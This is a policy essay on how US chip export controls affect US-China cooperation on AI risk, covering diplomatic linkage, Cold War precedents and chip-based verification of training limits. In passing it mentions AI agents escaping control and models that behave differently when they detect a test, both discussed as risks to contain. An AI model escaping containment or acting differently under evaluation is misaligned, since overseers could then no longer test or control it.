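China has suspended talks about shared dangers before, though over Taiwan rather than semiconductor controls. Diplomats call this linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on another. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks. On 17 July 2024, its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. The US State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

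These episodes show that Beijing will give up talks on nuclear danger to make a point about something else, so it could do the same with AI. They are poor evidence that it would do so over chips, because they were about Taiwan, which China treats as a question of sovereignty and ranks above almost everything else. Later events also count against a strong link to chips. The two countries agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, 38 days after the first chip rule, and military talks a year later, 29 days after the second rule. In Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons only four months after his government suspended the arms control talks.

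Taiwan is probably still the bigger threat to the AI dialogue. In September 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". If he approved the package, China could suspend the new dialogue, as it did the arms control talks in 2024.

To see how much chips add to the danger, suppose that five disputes (Taiwan, chips, minerals, sanctions and spying, say) each have a 10 per cent chance a year of making one side walk out. If the disputes are independent, the chance that the AI talks survive a year is

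0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

In this example, which uses invented figures, settling the chip dispute would raise the chance of avoiding a walkout to 66 per cent. When a walkout has several possible causes, removing one helps only a little. The chip and minerals disputes are linked, though, so settling both together might help more.

### Can rivals agree without trusting each other?

The third premise is that agreements need both talks and trust. They obviously need talks of some kind, but it is much less clear that they need trust. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the history of nuclear diplomacy holds lessons for the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union reached many agreements while each was preparing to destroy the other, because both wanted to avoid an accidental war.

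The Cold War shows that strict export controls, and anger over breaches of them, are compatible with major arms agreements. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Those controls were in force when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic nuclear arms in 1972, and when they agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987. That same year, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol because a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

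Hostile acts did delay some agreements. In January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to put off ratifying a second strategic arms treaty because the Soviets had invaded Afghanistan, though both sides still largely observed its limits for several years. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and did not return to nuclear talks until 1985.

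The comparison is less reassuring in two respects. First, the Soviet Union had little economic means of retaliating against CoCom, so those controls never set off an exchange like the one in 2025. Second, the early nuclear treaties covered what each side could check from outside. In 1963 the two governments, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. The Soviets had offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven.

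A similar division is likely with AI. Washington and Beijing need very little trust to exchange alerts or promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to do both. A limit on training large models would be more like the ban on underground tests, because violations are hard to detect from outside.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that AI is ready for arms control. When asked whether it was a suitable framework, he replied, "The short answer is no", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the United States and China perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges instead, for example on how to build test environments that a model can't escape, or how to test models that behave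 differently when they detect a test. These exchanges need no binding promises, but a government that accuses the other side of stealing its AI may be reluctant to share even that much.

### Controls as bargaining power

The opposite view is that chip controls create room for cooperation by giving China a reason to negotiate. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposing that democracies use their lead in AI, partly by limiting adversaries' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that give up competing with them. The missile talks of the 1980s offer some support. NATO deployed new missiles while offering to negotiate. The Soviets walked out, but later returned and signed a treaty that eliminated the missiles on both sides.

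So far, however, Washington has used its leverage over chips to obtain other things, such as magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue. There is no public record of an American offer to relax a chip control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. If Washington sees that lead as its defence, it will be reluctant to trade it for an agreement.

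As Huawei makes more chips, Beijing will have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for memory or accelerators. It is reasonable in principle to defend the controls as a source of bargaining power, but that power has yet to produce any cooperation on AI risk.

American domestic policy can also obstruct an agreement. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He expects resistance from an idea that is already US policy. Trump could hold these views even if China had never restricted gallium exports.

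### Did the truce make the 2026 talks possible?

The argument that the truce made room for cooperation on AI rests mostly on timing and on who did the negotiating. The two governments held no known formal AI talks during the tariff fight of 2025. They returned to the subject after the truce, and Fudan University (2026) credits the May summit in Beijing with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The September agreement came out of a state visit, which Xi would hardly have made with American tariffs at 145 per cent. He Lifeng and Bessent, who negotiated the truce, also discussed AI in New York.

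Both governments had reasons to talk about AI whether or not there was a truce. Agents that escape control can cross borders, and Chinese models had become powerful enough to worry Washington more. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

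The Geneva talks took place while Washington was tightening its controls, which is the best evidence that a truce isn't strictly necessary for talks. But they followed a summit that had eased tensions, and they led to no second round. AI progress probably created the demand for talks in 2026, and the truce gave the two presidents an occasion to agree to them. Without the truce, officials might have met at a lower level or later, but a leaders' agreement that autumn would have been much less likely.

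Linking AI to trade also has risks. Negotiators who handle AI alongside soybeans and tariffs can give ground on one to gain on another, and the AI talks may stop if the trade talks collapse. According to ABC News, the September summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Handling AI incidents through a similar military channel, or a separate one, would better protect the talks from a tariff dispute. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research organisation, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the new stability last.

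### Back doors and chip-based verification

The exchange most clearly makes cooperation harder on chip-based verification. A country that agreed to limit the size of its AI models would want to know that its rival was doing the same. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but not to determine whether the chips inside are training a model over the agreed size or recommending videos.

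Yonadav Shavit proposed using the chips themselves to check how AI models are trained in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors would then read the records of randomly chosen chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the log was true. They would also need to track where chips went, so that nobody could hide a data centre full of them.

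If a share q of a country's chips has worked on a forbidden model, and inspectors check s chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is about

1 − (1 − q)^s

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. They could therefore check a large country with modest effort, as long as every chip records its use accurately.

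Both governments would have reason to doubt those records. China suspects that American chips contain back doors and summoned Nvidia over the issue in 2025. A chip that reports on its own work to foreign inspectors could look like a back door. Washington would likewise worry that chips designed by Huawei could leave a forbidden model out of their records.

The exchange of controls makes this problem worse in two ways. American politicians and Nvidia have developed location checks mainly to enforce export controls, so Chinese officials first encountered this technology as a tool for keeping chips out of their country. An inspector who later proposed something similar for a treaty would have to overcome that history. American limits and Beijing's pressure on buyers have also pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Inspectors would therefore need a system that works on several families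 of chip designs, including some that only Chinese companies fully understand, whereas they could concentrate on one family if nearly all advanced AI ran on Nvidia hardware.

The damage to cooperation is easy to exaggerate. The Snowden documents had given China reason to distrust American hardware long before the chip controls. Even without the controls, China might well have refused American monitoring devices, as the Soviets resisted inspections for decades.

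Engineers also have ways to reduce the need for trust. In one method that arms control researchers have studied, the host country supplies a batch of identical instruments. The inspectors choose some at random to use and take others home to pull apart, so the host can't rig an instrument without a good chance of being caught. This would be harder with AI chips, since an H100 has 80 billion transistors in which to hide something. Inspectors could instead monitor a data centre's power use and network traffic with simpler devices that both countries had helped to build. They would learn less than they would from the chips' own records, but neither side would have to trust the other's processor.

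For now the harm is mostly potential, because neither government has publicly proposed a verified limit. It would become serious if a major accident made both want one quickly. They would then have to develop equipment that both could trust, which could take years, and a location checker built to catch smugglers would be a poor basis for it.

### Signs of erosion

If the exchange were wearing away the room for cooperation, it should leave visible signs.

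| Sign | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One side suspends AI talks over a chip control | No known case |
| Agreed meetings slip | Possibly: no announcement of the November round |
| Agreed channels exist only on paper | So far, as far as the public record goes |
| One side demands looser chip controls in return for AI talks | No public demand, though China complained about the controls in Geneva |
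| One side withdraws an earlier promise | No: the nuclear statement of 2024 still stands |
| Shared wording gets weaker | Partly |
| One side rejects technology that could verify an agreement | Yes, in China's objections to tracking and remote shutdown |

In Lima, the US and Chinese governments published almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, by the American account, they agreed on something broader, but they published no common sentence about it, so the evidence for that agreement is weaker. The chip dispute is probably not the main reason for this, since Trump prefers to announce agreements in interviews and the two governments also gave different accounts of their non-AI deals. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu found the same pattern in May, when both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it.

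The unstaffed channel is more worrying because it is the easiest problem to fix. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in October that the two sides start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would reveal no secrets and would not require either country to change its export rules, so chip controls will not be a good reason if the channel is still unstaffed by the spring.

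Trump and Xi could put the military pledge in writing and set a new date for the dialogue when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
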